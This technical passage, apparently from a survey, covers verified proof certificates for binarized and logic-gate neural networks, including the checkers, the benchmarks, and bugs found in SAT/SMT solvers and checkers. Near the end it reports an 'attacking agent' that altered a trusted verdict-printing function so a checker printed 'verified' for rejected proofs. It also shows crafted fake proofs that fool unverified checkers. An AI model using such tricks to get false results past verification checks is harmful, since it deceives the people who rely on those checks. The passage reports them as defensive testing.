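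The solver writes a proof with some hints missing, a second program fills them in, and a third, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks the result. The second program doesn't check the counting steps, and it doesn't need to be trusted, because the checker examines every step. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct down to its machine code, using CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They also had to restrict the solver. For example, it can no longer replace a variable in a neuron with an equivalent one, because the proof format has no step for this.

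Native counting also removes the need for a separate proof, such as VeriPB's, that the counter clauses match the votes, because the formula contains the votes themselves. The recipient can recompute each line from the weights and normalization constants.

### A bug in the solver

Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver when they ran their benchmark through the new checker. The bug involved neurons whose output is false. For example, if fewer than two of *x*<sub>1</sub>, ¬*x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are true, then at least two of ¬*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and ¬*x*<sub>3</sub> are true. The solver rewrites the first constraint as the second so that it only has to handle "at least" constraints.

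The program negated the literals in the constraint but did not update the lists that determine how a new value changes the counts, so a literal that had just become false could count as true. Wrong counts lead to wrong inferences, which can make the solver report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. Yang and colleagues write that conventional testing would not easily have caught the error. They fixed it before measuring the solver's performance.

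### The yes/no queries

The benchmark comes from Baluta and colleagues, who shrank the MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. They trained networks of four shapes, which classified between 76% and 88% of the test digits correctly:

- one hidden layer of 100 neurons
- two layers, of 50 and 20
- two layers, of 100 and 50
- three layers, of 200, 100 and 100

The benchmark has 960 queries, which matches two groups of 480 in the paper. One group combines 30 images, the four networks and four sizes of change (up to two flips, or three, four or five). The other uses networks retrained to resist attacks and allows up to two flips. The published percentages are consistent with the larger sizes meaning *exactly* three, four and five flips, so a claim about the whole neighbourhood of up to five flips needs four separate proofs.

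In 835 of the 960 queries, some permitted change leads to a different class, and one example is enough to show this. Yang and colleagues tested their proofs on the other 125, where the network is robust. They compared their tools with two existing combinations, one using CaDiCaL, which works on clauses, and the other using RoundingSat, which works on pseudo-Boolean constraints. Each program had a time limit of 500 seconds. The scores in the table are average times in seconds, counting each failure as twice the limit.

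| Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and checked | Score for solving | Score with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | 77 | 77 (62%) | 478 | 874 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | 123 | 67 (54%) | 72 | 1,068 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 (99%) | 16 | 60 |

RoundingSat solved nearly every query, but VeriPB could check only about half of its proofs in time. On the queries that both combinations finished, the new tools were 9 times faster than CaDiCaL with its checker and 18 times faster than RoundingSat with VeriPB. These ratios exclude queries on which the older tools timed out, so they probably understate the difference.

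Checking now also takes longer than solving, although the total time is much smaller. Judging by the scores, CaDiCaL took about 150 seconds to solve a typical finished query, and its checker took about 20 seconds to confirm the answer. The new solver took 16 seconds on average, and its checker about 30. Heule and colleagues recommend certificates where checking takes a fraction of the time needed to find the answer, so by their standard these networks have become a weaker case for certificates.

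All of these queries are also small enough for brute force. An image of 100 pixels has 5,051 versions with up to two flips, and at least 600 of the 960 queries have this limit. It has 75,287,520 versions with exactly five flips, and a program that classified a million images a second could check them in 75 seconds. The benchmark therefore measures the computing resources that proofs require, but none of its queries needs a solver. A query with ten flips would need one, since the same program would take about 200 days.

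### Counting the misclassified neighbours

Baluta and colleagues argue that learning whether a trained network has any misclassified neighbours is not very informative, because statistical training makes some unsurprising, and that it is more informative to count them. Exact counting is harder in general than finding one solution, so they use an approximate counter. Yang and colleagues built a version that handles neurons directly and produces certificates.

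The counter adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each one requires an odd or an even number of randomly chosen bits to be true, which removes about half the remaining solutions. When few enough remain, the solver lists them all. If 18 constraints leave 64 solutions, for example, the estimate is 64 × 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 16.8 million.

Two parameters describe how good the estimate *c* is. With a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ, the true count *N* satisfies

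*N* / (1 + ε) ≤ *c* ≤ (1 + ε) *N*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If a network misclassifies 1,000 neighbours of an image, the estimate then lies between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%.

That guarantee is too loose for many comparisons. With the same parameters, Baluta and colleagues report an average of 561 misclassified versions within two flips for the network with 100 hidden neurons, and 789 for the one with 50 and 20. The second figure is only 1.4 times the first, so the guarantee alone doesn't establish which network is more robust. Their table also gives lower averages for the network with 100 and 50 neurons than for the 100-neuron network at every size up to four flips, which contradicts their statement that the 100-neuron network has fewer misclassified inputs than the other three.

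The estimates may be much closer to the true counts than the guarantee requires. When Baluta and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.1 for three formulas about income predictions, the estimates changed by at most about 10%, and the counter took 16 times as long.

A counting certificate lists the solutions that remained after the parity constraints were added. The checker confirms that each is a solution and uses a proof of unsatisfiability to confirm that there are no others. A separate proof in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL shows that the counting method meets its stated tolerance and confidence. That guarantee depends on the parity constraints being random, which the certificate cannot prove.

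With 5,000 seconds for each program, Yang and colleagues got these results on all 960 queries:

| Formula | Counted | Counted and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses only | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| With neurons as single constraints | 832 | 827 (86%) |

The older method usually failed at the checking stage. Its certificates must record the value of every variable in each solution, including those the encoding adds for the neurons. The new method was 218 times faster on average, but this figure covers only the queries that both methods certified, at most 41 of the 960. Judging from the scores, the new method took an average of about two minutes to count and nearly four to check each query it finished. The counter also finishes fewer queries in time when it has to produce certificates, since it completes 868 without them.

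### What makes a network expensive to certify

The size of a clause encoding depends on the number of neurons, the number of inputs to each neuron and the thresholds. With native counting, the formula has only one line per neuron, so the total running time depends mainly on the solver's search. A longer search also produces a longer proof. High thresholds lengthen the proof further, because a clause recording why a neuron reached a threshold of 50 must include 50 inputs.

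More flips make the search harder, especially in deep networks. Baluta and colleagues limited their clause-based counter to 24 hours per formula. For the network with 400 hidden neurons, it finished all 30 images at up to two flips but timed out on 17 of the 30 at five flips. That network accounted for 27 of the 31 timeouts in their study.

The trained weights can affect solving time even more than the network's size. Jia and Rinard compared two small convolutional networks for classifying digits. Both classified over 97% of the test digits correctly, and most of their weights were zero, 81% in the first and 84% in the second. The average solving time was 756 seconds for the first and 0.002 seconds for the second. In the first network, only 16% of the weights in the first layer were zero, compared with 91% in the second. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many small patches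 of the image, so each nonzero weight there adds an input to many neurons.

They also trained a larger network with a penalty on high thresholds. The average threshold fell from 148 to about 3, and the average solving time fell from over 2,400 seconds to 0.009 seconds. A low threshold helps because a few true inputs are enough to settle the neuron's output. The network's accuracy on digits fell from 98.9% to 97.0%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the same penalty lowered accuracy much more, from 53.9% to 38.8%.

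The larger digit network has about 48,000 binary neurons, judging by its layer dimensions. MiniSatCS could handle it within milliseconds, but without producing proofs. Yang and colleagues' certified results cover networks with 70 to 400 hidden neurons, 100 binary inputs and at most five flips. They did not test networks trained to have low thresholds. Proofs for such networks would probably be short, since their solver makes the same kinds of inference as MiniSatCS, and training for low thresholds is the most promising way to reach larger sizes. Yang and colleagues name binarized vision and language models as future targets, but nobody seems to have published certified results for either.

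## Logic gate networks and claims about a whole model

The approved loan applicant has a valid certificate, and the lender could produce one for each of the other fifteen possible applicants. Suppose the lender has also promised never to approve anyone with a prior default. To test this promise, an auditor keeps the model's nine clauses, adds the one-literal clauses *b* and *y*, and leaves the other features open. The solver finds an assignment with *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, because rule *r*<sub>2</sub> approves anyone with collateral and without high debt, whatever their record. Income makes no difference, so the model breaks the promise for two of the sixteen possible applicants. An auditor who checked only the certificates for the other fourteen would not find the violation.

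If the lender adds "not *b*" to *r*<sub>2</sub>, the same query becomes unsatisfiable. Let the new clause ¬*r*<sub>2</sub> ∨ ¬*b* be number 10, and let *b* and *y* be numbers 11 and 12. The proof is then one line:

`13 0 11 2 10 12 7 0`

Neither rule can apply to an applicant with a default, and clause 7 requires a rule for any approval. (Clause 6 also gains the literal *b*, but the proof doesn't use it.) This line covers all eight applicants with a default.

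A fixed number of point receipts covers a smaller share of the possible inputs as a model gains features. With 30 true/false features there are 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, so a million receipts for different inputs cover about 0.09% of them. With 100 features, a million receipts cover less than one part in 10<sup>24</sup>.

A million decisions are still good statistical evidence. If an auditor draws the inputs at random and none violates the claimed property, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million inputs do. With 30 features, that still allows about 3,000 violations, and an applicant who wants to exploit one will not search at random. The auditor should therefore test every input, which takes 18 minutes for 30 features at a million inputs a second but would take 36 years for 50.

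### Layers of two-input gates

A proof about a whole model is easier to attempt if the model is already a logical circuit. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train such circuits for tasks like image recognition. A logic gate network consists of layers of gates such as AND and XOR. Each gate takes two outputs of the previous layer and computes one of the sixteen possible Boolean functions of two bits. The gates in the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most gates that output true. Petersen and colleagues report classifying over a million handwritten digits a second on a single processor core.

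Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, requires outputs that change smoothly, but a gate's output jumps between 0 and 1. Training therefore uses a relaxed version of the network, in which signals can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and "*p* and *q*" becomes the product *p* × *q*. Each neuron computes a weighted mixture of all sixteen functions. The wiring is random and stays fixed, so training only adjusts the weights. After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight.

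The two versions can disagree. Suppose a neuron's mixture is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the relaxed neuron outputs 0.4. The finished gate is an AND, so it outputs 0. Over many layers, such differences can change the predicted class.

A SAT solver works on the network after its gates are fixed, which is also the version people would deploy, so any accuracy figure given with a proof should come from that version. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that fixing the gates can lower accuracy by 3% on the same data. The gap is small for digits and occurs mostly on harder tasks such as CIFAR10. They reduced it by 98% by adding random noise during training and using a single gate per neuron whenever the network makes a prediction. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), which uses a different architecture,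 reports hardly any difference on CIFAR10 late in training.

The finished circuit may not be the best one available, even if its accuracy is close to the relaxed network's. Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that choosing each neuron's highest-weighted gate can produce a circuit that is worse than the best by a fixed amount, even if the relaxed network is optimal and every neuron gives one gate much more weight than the others. The circuit and the relaxed network can also disagree on some inputs despite having similar accuracy, so a proof about one doesn't establish the same result for the other.

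Some later variants learn more than the gates. The one in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also learns the wiring and the thresholds that turn numbers into bits. For such a model, a claim about every applicant over 40 depends on the learned thresholds, so the receipt has to list them.

### From gates to clauses

The Tseitin encoding treats a gate like a rule. An XOR gate *g* with inputs *p* and *q* takes four clauses:

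- ¬*g* ∨ *p* ∨ *q*
- ¬*g* ∨ ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q*
- *g* ∨ ¬*p* ∨ *q*
- *g* ∨ *p* ∨ ¬*q*

No other gate needs more.

| Type of gate | Number among the sixteen | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 2 | 1 |
| copy or negation of one input | 4 | 2 |
| AND or OR, with or without negations | 8 | 3 |
| XOR or its negation | 2 | 4 |

Yousefi and colleagues describe a network for handwritten digits with six layers of 64,000 gates. Encoding all 384,000 gates takes at most about 1.5 million clauses. The largest clause formulas for Baluta and colleagues' binarized networks had about four times as many clauses, even with only 400 hidden neurons, because each of those neurons counts over as many as 200 inputs.

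Counting is needed again at the end of the network, where each of the ten digits has a group of 6,400 gates. A sequential counter for one group would take 41 million variables, a hundred times the number of gates in the network. Binary adders are far more compact. An adder for three bits takes five gates, and counting 6,400 bits takes fewer than 6,400 adders, so all ten groups need at most 320,000 gates. But unit propagation can derive little from an adder until most of its inputs have values. Another option would be the counting lines that Yang and colleagues introduced for binarized networks. A single line would encode that more gates are true for 3 than for 8, using 12,800 literals, with those for 8 negated, and a threshold of 6,401.

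Whole-model claims also require checking that the formula doesn't contradict itself for any input. The faulty loan encoding did so for people with a stable income and no default. This is easy to check in a gate network by trying the four combinations of each gate's inputs and confirming that its clauses allow exactly one output. Each gate depends only on the layer before it, so if every gate passes, every input of the network has exactly one satisfying assignment. The network above needs about 1.5 million of these small checks, and adders made of gates can be checked the same way.

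### Comparing two inputs

The lender's promise about defaults concerns one applicant at a time. Robustness and fairness concern pairs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that a robustness claim about one input gives no guarantee for any other, so it cannot show that a network as a whole is robust. They state the global versions as follows, where ε is a tolerance:

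- **Global robustness:** for all inputs **x** and **x′**, if they differ by at most ε, the model gives them the same class.
- **Global fairness:** for all inputs **x** and **x′**, if they have different values of a sensitive feature and differ by at most ε in the others, the model gives them the same class.

The formula for checking such a claim contains two copies of the model, one for each input. Further clauses limit how far the inputs may differ and require the two copies to output different classes. A satisfying assignment gives a pair of inputs that violates the claim. If none exists, the claim holds for all pairs.

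Hardware engineers use a similar construction, the miter, to test whether a circuit matches its specification. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) builds a miter from two circuits that receive the same inputs, and uses a refutation proof to show that they never disagree. A fairness query instead compares two copies of one circuit on different inputs.

Suppose a regulator forbids the lender to treat people differently because of collateral. The formula describes two applicants with the same *a*, *b* and *d*, but *c* is true for the first and false for the second, and it requires their outputs *y* and *y′* to differ. The solver could return two people who have no stable income, no default and no high debt, where the one with collateral gets the loan and the other doesn't. Eight pairs of applicants differ only in collateral, and the model treats the two applicants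 differently in three of those pairs.

The two copies in this formula can share rule *r*<sub>1</sub>, because collateral doesn't affect it. In a logic gate network, most of the second copy is redundant for the same reason. If the digit network's input has 784 pixels, each pixel feeds about 163 gates in the first layer on average, and each gate feeds two in the next. Over six layers, one pixel can therefore affect about 10,300 gates, less than 3% of the network. A query that changes one known input needs second copies of only those gates, plus the final counts. In a fully connected binarized network, every input affects every neuron. Global robustness doesn't benefit in the same way, because any input may change, and which one isn't known when the formula is built.

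Solvers can also find matching parts of two circuits during the search. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised solvers for formulas that compare two Boolean networks. One of their techniques simulates both networks on many inputs, looks for gates that always seem to agree, and proves these agreements one by one, which makes it easier to decide whether the networks are equivalent. When they are, the solvers write a proof that an external checker can replay.

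### Why global robustness needs a margin

The definition of global robustness above is too strict because only a constant model satisfies it. One can turn any input into any other by flipping one bit at a time, so if no single flip ever changes the class, the model gives every input the same class.

Global fairness has the same problem if even one non-sensitive feature may change along with the sensitive one. The class must then stay the same whether the sensitive feature changes alone or both change, so the second feature can't affect the class either. Fairness without tolerance is sensible, because it only requires that the sensitive feature make no difference when everything else is equal.

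Athavale and colleagues solve the problem by exempting uncertain decisions. Their condition applies to a pair of inputs only if the model's confidence in at least one of them is above a threshold κ. Confidence is the highest class probability, which the network computes from its scores with the softmax formula. The model is allowed to change its answer near the boundary between two classes as long as its confidence is low on both sides.

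Softmax uses exponentials, which the leading verifiers for ordinary neural networks didn't support, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with a linear approximation that errs on the safe side. For a logic gate network with two classes, the condition can be exact. The score of a class is its number of true gates divided by a constant τ. If *n*<sub>1</sub> gates are true for the predicted class and *n*<sub>2</sub> for the other, the confidence is

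1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>)/τ</sup>),

and this is above κ exactly when

*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> > τ ln(κ / (1 − κ)).

With τ = 10 and κ = 0.9, the right side is 21.97, so "more than 90% confident" means a lead of at least 22 gates, which is a cardinality constraint. With more than two classes, the confidence depends on all the counts together, so it would be simpler to write the claim in terms of the lead.

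Suppose we add a margin to the loan model by counting an approval as confident only if both rules fire. Each feature appears in only one rule, so if one feature changes, the other rule still fires and the applicant is still approved. No single change can therefore turn a confident approval into a refusal. This claim is true for the whole model, but only one of the sixteen applicants gets a confident approval.

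If the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the claim is true of any model. Athavale and colleagues suggest searching for the lowest threshold at which the network is robust or fair, which prevents the model's owner from choosing a convenient one. It would also help to know what share of real cases lies above that threshold, since a claim that covers only 2% of applicants is of little use to the rest.

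### Results for logic gate networks

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, introduced a SAT encoding for checking global robustness and fairness in logic gate networks. They evaluated it on five benchmark datasets, including a new variant with five classes. They concluded that the networks are easy to verify and still predict well, and attributed this to their structure, in which gates replace multiplications and each gate has few connections.

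This is evidence that solvers can handle two-copy queries about trained networks, which go further than the neighbourhood tests on Tsetlin machines. It isn't yet evidence about certificates, because the paper's abstract claims verification but doesn't mention proofs for a separate checker. Its results therefore depend on the solver being correct, as did the early results on binarized networks. Adding proofs should be easier for logic gate networks than it was for binarized ones, because an encoding in plain clauses works with standard solvers and LRAT checkers. No later study seems to have measured how long the proofs would be for a logic gate network.

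Later work addresses controllers, which choose actions instead of classes. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) uses networks of small lookup tables, each with *k* binary inputs and one output bit. When *k* = 2, the tables are ordinary gates. A table with six inputs needs at most 64 clauses, so the same encoding works for these networks. But a controller's safety depends on how its actions affect a vehicle or machine over time, which clauses about the circuit alone cannot express.

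### What the stated property leaves out

A model that refuses everyone would pass every test in this section. It never approves anyone with a default, it treats applicants with and without collateral alike, and no flip changes its decision. Proofs of these properties therefore do not show whether the model is useful.

Accuracy is a different kind of claim because it compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. The rules and gates don't include whether an applicant repaid the loan, so no formula built from them can determine it. One could add a labelled test set to the formula and prove that the model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, but running the model on those cases shows the same thing. How well the model will do on new applicants is a statistical question, and the answer depends on whether the test cases resemble them.

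A fairness proof can hold for a model that learned from unfair decisions. Suppose past loan officers refused everyone from one district, and the model, trained on their decisions, learns to approve only and all applicants from elsewhere. Changing an applicant's ethnic group while keeping the district fixed never changes the result, so the model meets the definition of global fairness for every possible input, even with the tolerance set to zero. But if 90% of one group and 10% of another live in the district, the model approves 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The proof is correct, but it covers less than most people mean by fairness. A proof about the model also cannot show that the officers' decisions were wrong, because that would require records of who would have repaid.

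Stated properties can also conflict. The lender might promise never to approve anyone with a default and always to approve anyone with collateral and without high debt. The original rules satisfy the second promise but violate the first, and the corrected rules do the reverse. No model can satisfy both, because they require opposite decisions for the two possible applicants who have a default and collateral but not high debt. A solver can detect this conflict from the promises alone, before anyone trains a model.

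### Named failures and counterexamples

Much is still worth proving within these limits. Many rules that lenders and regulators care about are prohibitions, which are easy to write as a clause or two. Once the lender has corrected *r*<sub>2</sub>, the proof rules out an approval after a default for every applicant, including kinds of applicant who appear in no test set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes a similar point about learned components in software. Of the techniques it considers for checking such software, only network verification determines whether any input in a declared set can change a component's output. People must still declare the right set and the right property, but they can argue about a written property in a way that they can't argue about a test score.

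A failed proof is also useful. The lender's counterexample was a person with a default and collateral, which showed which rule needed another condition. Adding it changed the decision for two of the sixteen applicants. In other cases, the people responsible may decide that the promise is wrong rather than the model.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for automatically repairing controllers that fail a check. The controllers are lookup-table circuits that divide the possible situations into cells and choose one action for each. The verifier calculates, step by step, which situations the vehicle could reach, and rounds the result outwards so that it misses none. It doesn't use a SAT proof. If any reachable situation is unsafe, the method goes back through the earlier steps to find cells where a different action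 would have avoided it. It then adds a small circuit that changes the action only in those cells.

One of their controllers steered a simulated car through 1,000 test drives without an unsafe event, but the verifier couldn't certify it and found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, and the controller then passed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues can't tell whether the original fault was real. The test drives rarely reached several of the repaired cells, so they may have missed a rare failure, or the outward rounding may have included situations that the car could never reach. An exact encoding of a classifier avoids this ambiguity because each counterexample is an input that anyone can run the model on.

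In another of their tests, a car has to avoid hitting the one in front. They repaired five controllers and certified each for unlimited time from about 96% of the relevant safe starting positions. The average reward, which measures how well the controllers do their task, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. All five guarantees assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so they don't apply if it brakes.

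## When the solver or the proof checker is wrong

With a certificate, the lender has to trust the proof checker instead of the solver. This helps when the solver has a bug, as happened with the binarized networks, where the new checker exposed it. A bug in the checker is more serious because no later step would catch it. If the checker accepts an invalid proof, the lender holds a certificate for a decision that its model may never have made. Philipp looked for bugs in both the solver and the checker.

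### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's project is a toolchain in which a solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its proof. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and correctness proofs, and no human reviewed either. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee.

The agents wrote two checkers for most proof formats, including LRAT. They defined one in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, proved there that it accepts only valid refutations, and had Isabelle generate a program from the definition. The other is a faster Rust program, which they verified with Verus, a tool that turns a program and its specification into queries for the solver z3.

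A bug in z3 could therefore have allowed a faulty Rust checker to pass verification. To rule this out, the agents extended z3 to write proofs, and the project's checkers confirmed all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, which include the checkers themselves. A checker generated from Isabelle also accepted each of these proofs. Its correctness doesn't depend on Verus or z3, so the argument isn't circular.

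Philipp then compared existing tools with the new checkers, another solver, and exhaustive enumeration of small cases. These comparisons revealed faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. Several of the solvers are SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to numbers and other kinds of data.

| Tool | Fault | Status on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| drat-trim (checker) | misreads numbers with a leading zero | reported, no answer yet |
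| lrat-check (checker) | accepts an empty clause without a conflict | already known, fix proposed |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 (checker) | lets a clause that is always true force a value | confirmed; the development version rejects the proof |
| Sundance (SMT solver) | keeps conditions that the user has withdrawn | fix planned |
| z3 (SMT solver) | wrong answers about finite sets and, with unusual settings, about integer division | three reports closed, two of them with a fix |
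| Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 (bit-vector solvers) | confuse local names with outer ones | fixed in Bitwuzla 0.10.0; Boolector is no longer maintained |
| clasp (solver for logic programs) | loses solutions while simplifying some rules | fixed |

The evidence for these faults is strong because each comes with a small input that anyone can run, and most maintainers who received a report confirmed or fixed the problem. Many of the solver faults occur only with features that a rule classifier's formula doesn't use. The three checker faults involve plain clauses, so they could affect a receipt.

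### A formula that drat-trim misreads

The test case for drat-trim is a formula file with three lines:

`p cnf 10 2`
`8 0`
`-010 0`

The header declares ten variables and two clauses, which require *x*<sub>8</sub> to be true and *x*<sub>10</sub> to be false. The proof is the single line `0`, which adds the empty clause. A correct checker must reject this proof because the formula is satisfiable.

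But drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 in the last clause as −8. The clause becomes ¬*x*<sub>8</sub>, which contradicts the clause before it. The empty clause then follows by unit propagation, and drat-trim reports "verified". The project's own checkers read −010 as −10 and reject the proof.

An encoder could trigger this fault by accident if it padded all numbers to the same width with leading zeros. Padding would be harmless in the loan formula, because its variables only go up to 7 and those numbers are the same in octal. With ten or more variables, drat-trim could check a different formula from the one in the receipt. Someone who wanted a false certificate could also add a leading zero on purpose, and few people would spot it among a million clauses.

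The other two checkers read their test files correctly but accept invalid steps. The test file for lrat-check contains the clauses *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> and ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub>, which both hold whenever *x*<sub>2</sub> is true. Even so, lrat-check accepts the proof `3 0 0`, which adds the empty clause without any hints. Because of the same fault, the line `15 0 0` would presumably certify any decision about the loan. The test file for lrat-trim contains the clauses *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> and ¬*x*<sub>1</sub>, and the proof is `3 0 1 2 0`. The first hint refers to a clause that is always true and so can't force a value, but lrat-trim accepts it as if it did.

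A solver is unlikely to write such proofs by accident, but a dishonest sender could write them in seconds, so a recipient who doesn't trust the sender should use a verified checker. Philipp tested the verified LRAT checkers on five fake proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable, including an empty clause without hints, and the checkers rejected all five.

### A valid proof of another problem

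Sundance is a new SMT solver for verifying programs, and it writes proofs. Its test case has six commands.

| Command | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(declare-const x Int)` | *x* is a whole number |
| `(push 1)` | start a temporary section |
| `(assert (= x 1))` | require *x* = 1 |
| `(pop 1)` | end the section and withdraw everything in it |
| `(assert (= x 2))` | require *x* = 2 |
| `(check-sat)` | can the current conditions hold together? |

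By the last command, only the condition *x* = 2 still applies, so the answer should be "satisfiable". Sundance ignores `push` and `pop`, so it keeps both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. It returns "unsatisfiable", with a proof that *x* cannot equal both. The verified LRAT checker accepts this proof.

The checker correctly accepts this proof, because the proof refutes the formula the checker received. But Sundance wrote that formula, and it differs from the user's problem. In the drat-trim case, the checker received the right file and gave the wrong result. A better LRAT checker would fix the drat-trim case, but no LRAT checker could detect the Sundance error from the formula and proof alone.

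The same error could occur at the lender. Suppose an employee keeps one solver session open all day, loads the model once, and adds and then withdraws each applicant's features. If the solver keeps the withdrawn features, an applicant without a default who follows one with a default creates a contradiction, because *b* is now both true and false. From then on, the solver can produce a valid proof of any decision for any applicant. Methods that search for explanations may also reuse one session for many questions, so they run the same risk.

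The satisfying assignment in a point receipt exposes this error, because no assignment makes *b* both true and false. A more general remedy is for the recipient to rebuild the formula and give the checker that version instead of the solver's. The project's checkers for SMT proofs similarly read the user's original commands with their own parser, and they certify an answer only if every condition in the proof is still in force at that point.

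### The trusted parts of a verified checker

The theorem about the Rust checker for LRAT guarantees that if the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file represent some formula that no assignment satisfies. The theorem doesn't cover rejections, so, as Philipp points out, a checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid proofs would still satisfy it. An applicant who wants to prove something against a lender therefore shouldn't rely on a checker that the lender supplied.

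Even when the checker accepts a proof, the theorem covers only the program as written. For it to apply to a "verified" message on a screen, several other parts must also work correctly. The table compares these parts for Philipp's Rust checker and cake_lpr, another verified LRAT checker. The entries for cake_lpr follow the list of trusted parts in CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*.

| Part | Rust checker | cake_lpr |
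|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | parser verified against a written grammar, which people must get right | definition of the parser trusted |
| Meaning of "unsatisfiable" | definition trusted | definition trusted |
| Compiler | trusted | verified, so the proof reaches the machine code |
| Proof tool | Verus trusted, except for the z3 answers that other checkers confirmed | the theorem prover HOL4 trusted |
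| Input and output | code that prints the verdict trusted | model of how the program interacts with its system trusted |
| Hardware and operating system | trusted | trusted |

The definitions are short enough for people to read. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is 26 lines long. The Rust checker has its own 276-line copy of the specification. The agents reviewed and tested whether the two match, but did not prove that they do.

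Printing the verdict caused problems twice. In an early version of the Rust checker, someone could swap the calls for "accept" and "reject", and the program would still pass verification while printing "verified" for every bad proof. After the agents fixed this, an attacking agent changed the trusted function that prints the verdict so that a setting outside the program could replace its message. The altered checker also passed verification and could print "verified" for a proof it had rejected, although its exit code still signalled the rejection. Another tool now compares the printing function with a stored fingerprint and stops if anything has changed.

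Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus that the project uses, and each can let a false claim about a program pass. Checking z3's answers doesn't catch these bugs, because Verus sends z3 the wrong query and z3 solves it correctly. The Isabelle checker helps because it depends on neither Verus nor the Rust compiler, so a false certificate would have to get past two different sets of tools. But AI models from the same family wrote both checkers and could have made the same mistake in both.

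A hardware fault can also affect the checker's own run, but repeating that run on another computer is usually cheap.

Verified checking also no longer has to be slow. On large LRAT proofs, the Rust checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim when using one thread, and took 38% of lrat-trim's time when using eight. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the 29 proofs that both checked, although cake_lpr's guarantee covers more. The ratios are approximate because Philipp ran these tests on a laptop that was doing other work, but they still leave little reason to rely on an unverified checker when accepting a receipt.

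### Checking while the solver runs

Very long proofs are hard to store, but each step can instead be checked as the solver produces it, as in the single-solver run for *Happy Ending*. Checking steps this way is harder when hundreds of solver threads work on one formula and share learned clauses, because a step in one thread may depend on a clause from another. Collecting every step in one file creates a bottleneck.

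Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, describe a method without such a file, called ImpCheck. It uses three kinds of small trusted program:

- A parser reads the formula and gives it a fingerprint.
- Each solver thread has its own checker, which confirms every clause the thread derives and gives the clause a fingerprint.
- A confirmer tests the fingerprint on the final answer.

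When a thread receives a clause from elsewhere, its checker doesn't repeat the derivation. It only tests the fingerprint, which for a clause *c* with number *i* is

*H<sub>K</sub>*(*i*, *c*, fingerprint of the formula).

*H* is a scrambling function and *K* is a secret key that only the trusted programs share. If the solver alters or invents a clause, it can't calculate the matching fingerprint, and a random 64-bit guess has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> chance of being right. The calculation also includes the formula's own fingerprint, so clauses derived from another formula don't pass.

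Schreiber and colleagues report that an earlier version of ImpCheck added at most 42% to the solver's running time on average. Their new version, which handles sessions in which the formula changes between questions, added less than 33% on up to 1,216 processor cores. The programs total under 2,000 lines, but nobody had formally verified them.

Tan, Schreiber, Åman Pohjola and Myreen did this in *Verified Real-time Proof Checking for Large-Scale SAT Solving*, a paper for the FMCAD conference in September 2026. They also proved that an abstract model of solving, sharing and checking is sound. According to *FMCAD'26* (2026), SAtRes' announcement of the paper, the verified programs add less than 20% to the running time of solving with unverified real-time checks. Adding 20% on top of the earlier 42% would bring the total overhead over unchecked solving to about 70%, but this is only a rough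 guide because the two figures come from different experiments.

Real-time checking of this kind leaves no proof behind, which Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard for others to trust a result. A lender could use it to check a large claim about the whole model for itself, but a regulator would have to trust that the lender ran the right programs and kept the key secret, or repeat the whole computation. A stored proof is therefore better for a receipt whenever it is small enough to keep.

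### Verifiers that write no proofs

Many tools for verifying ordinary neural networks compete each year in VNN-COMP. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool that reports a violated property has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. No proof is required when a tool reports that the property holds.

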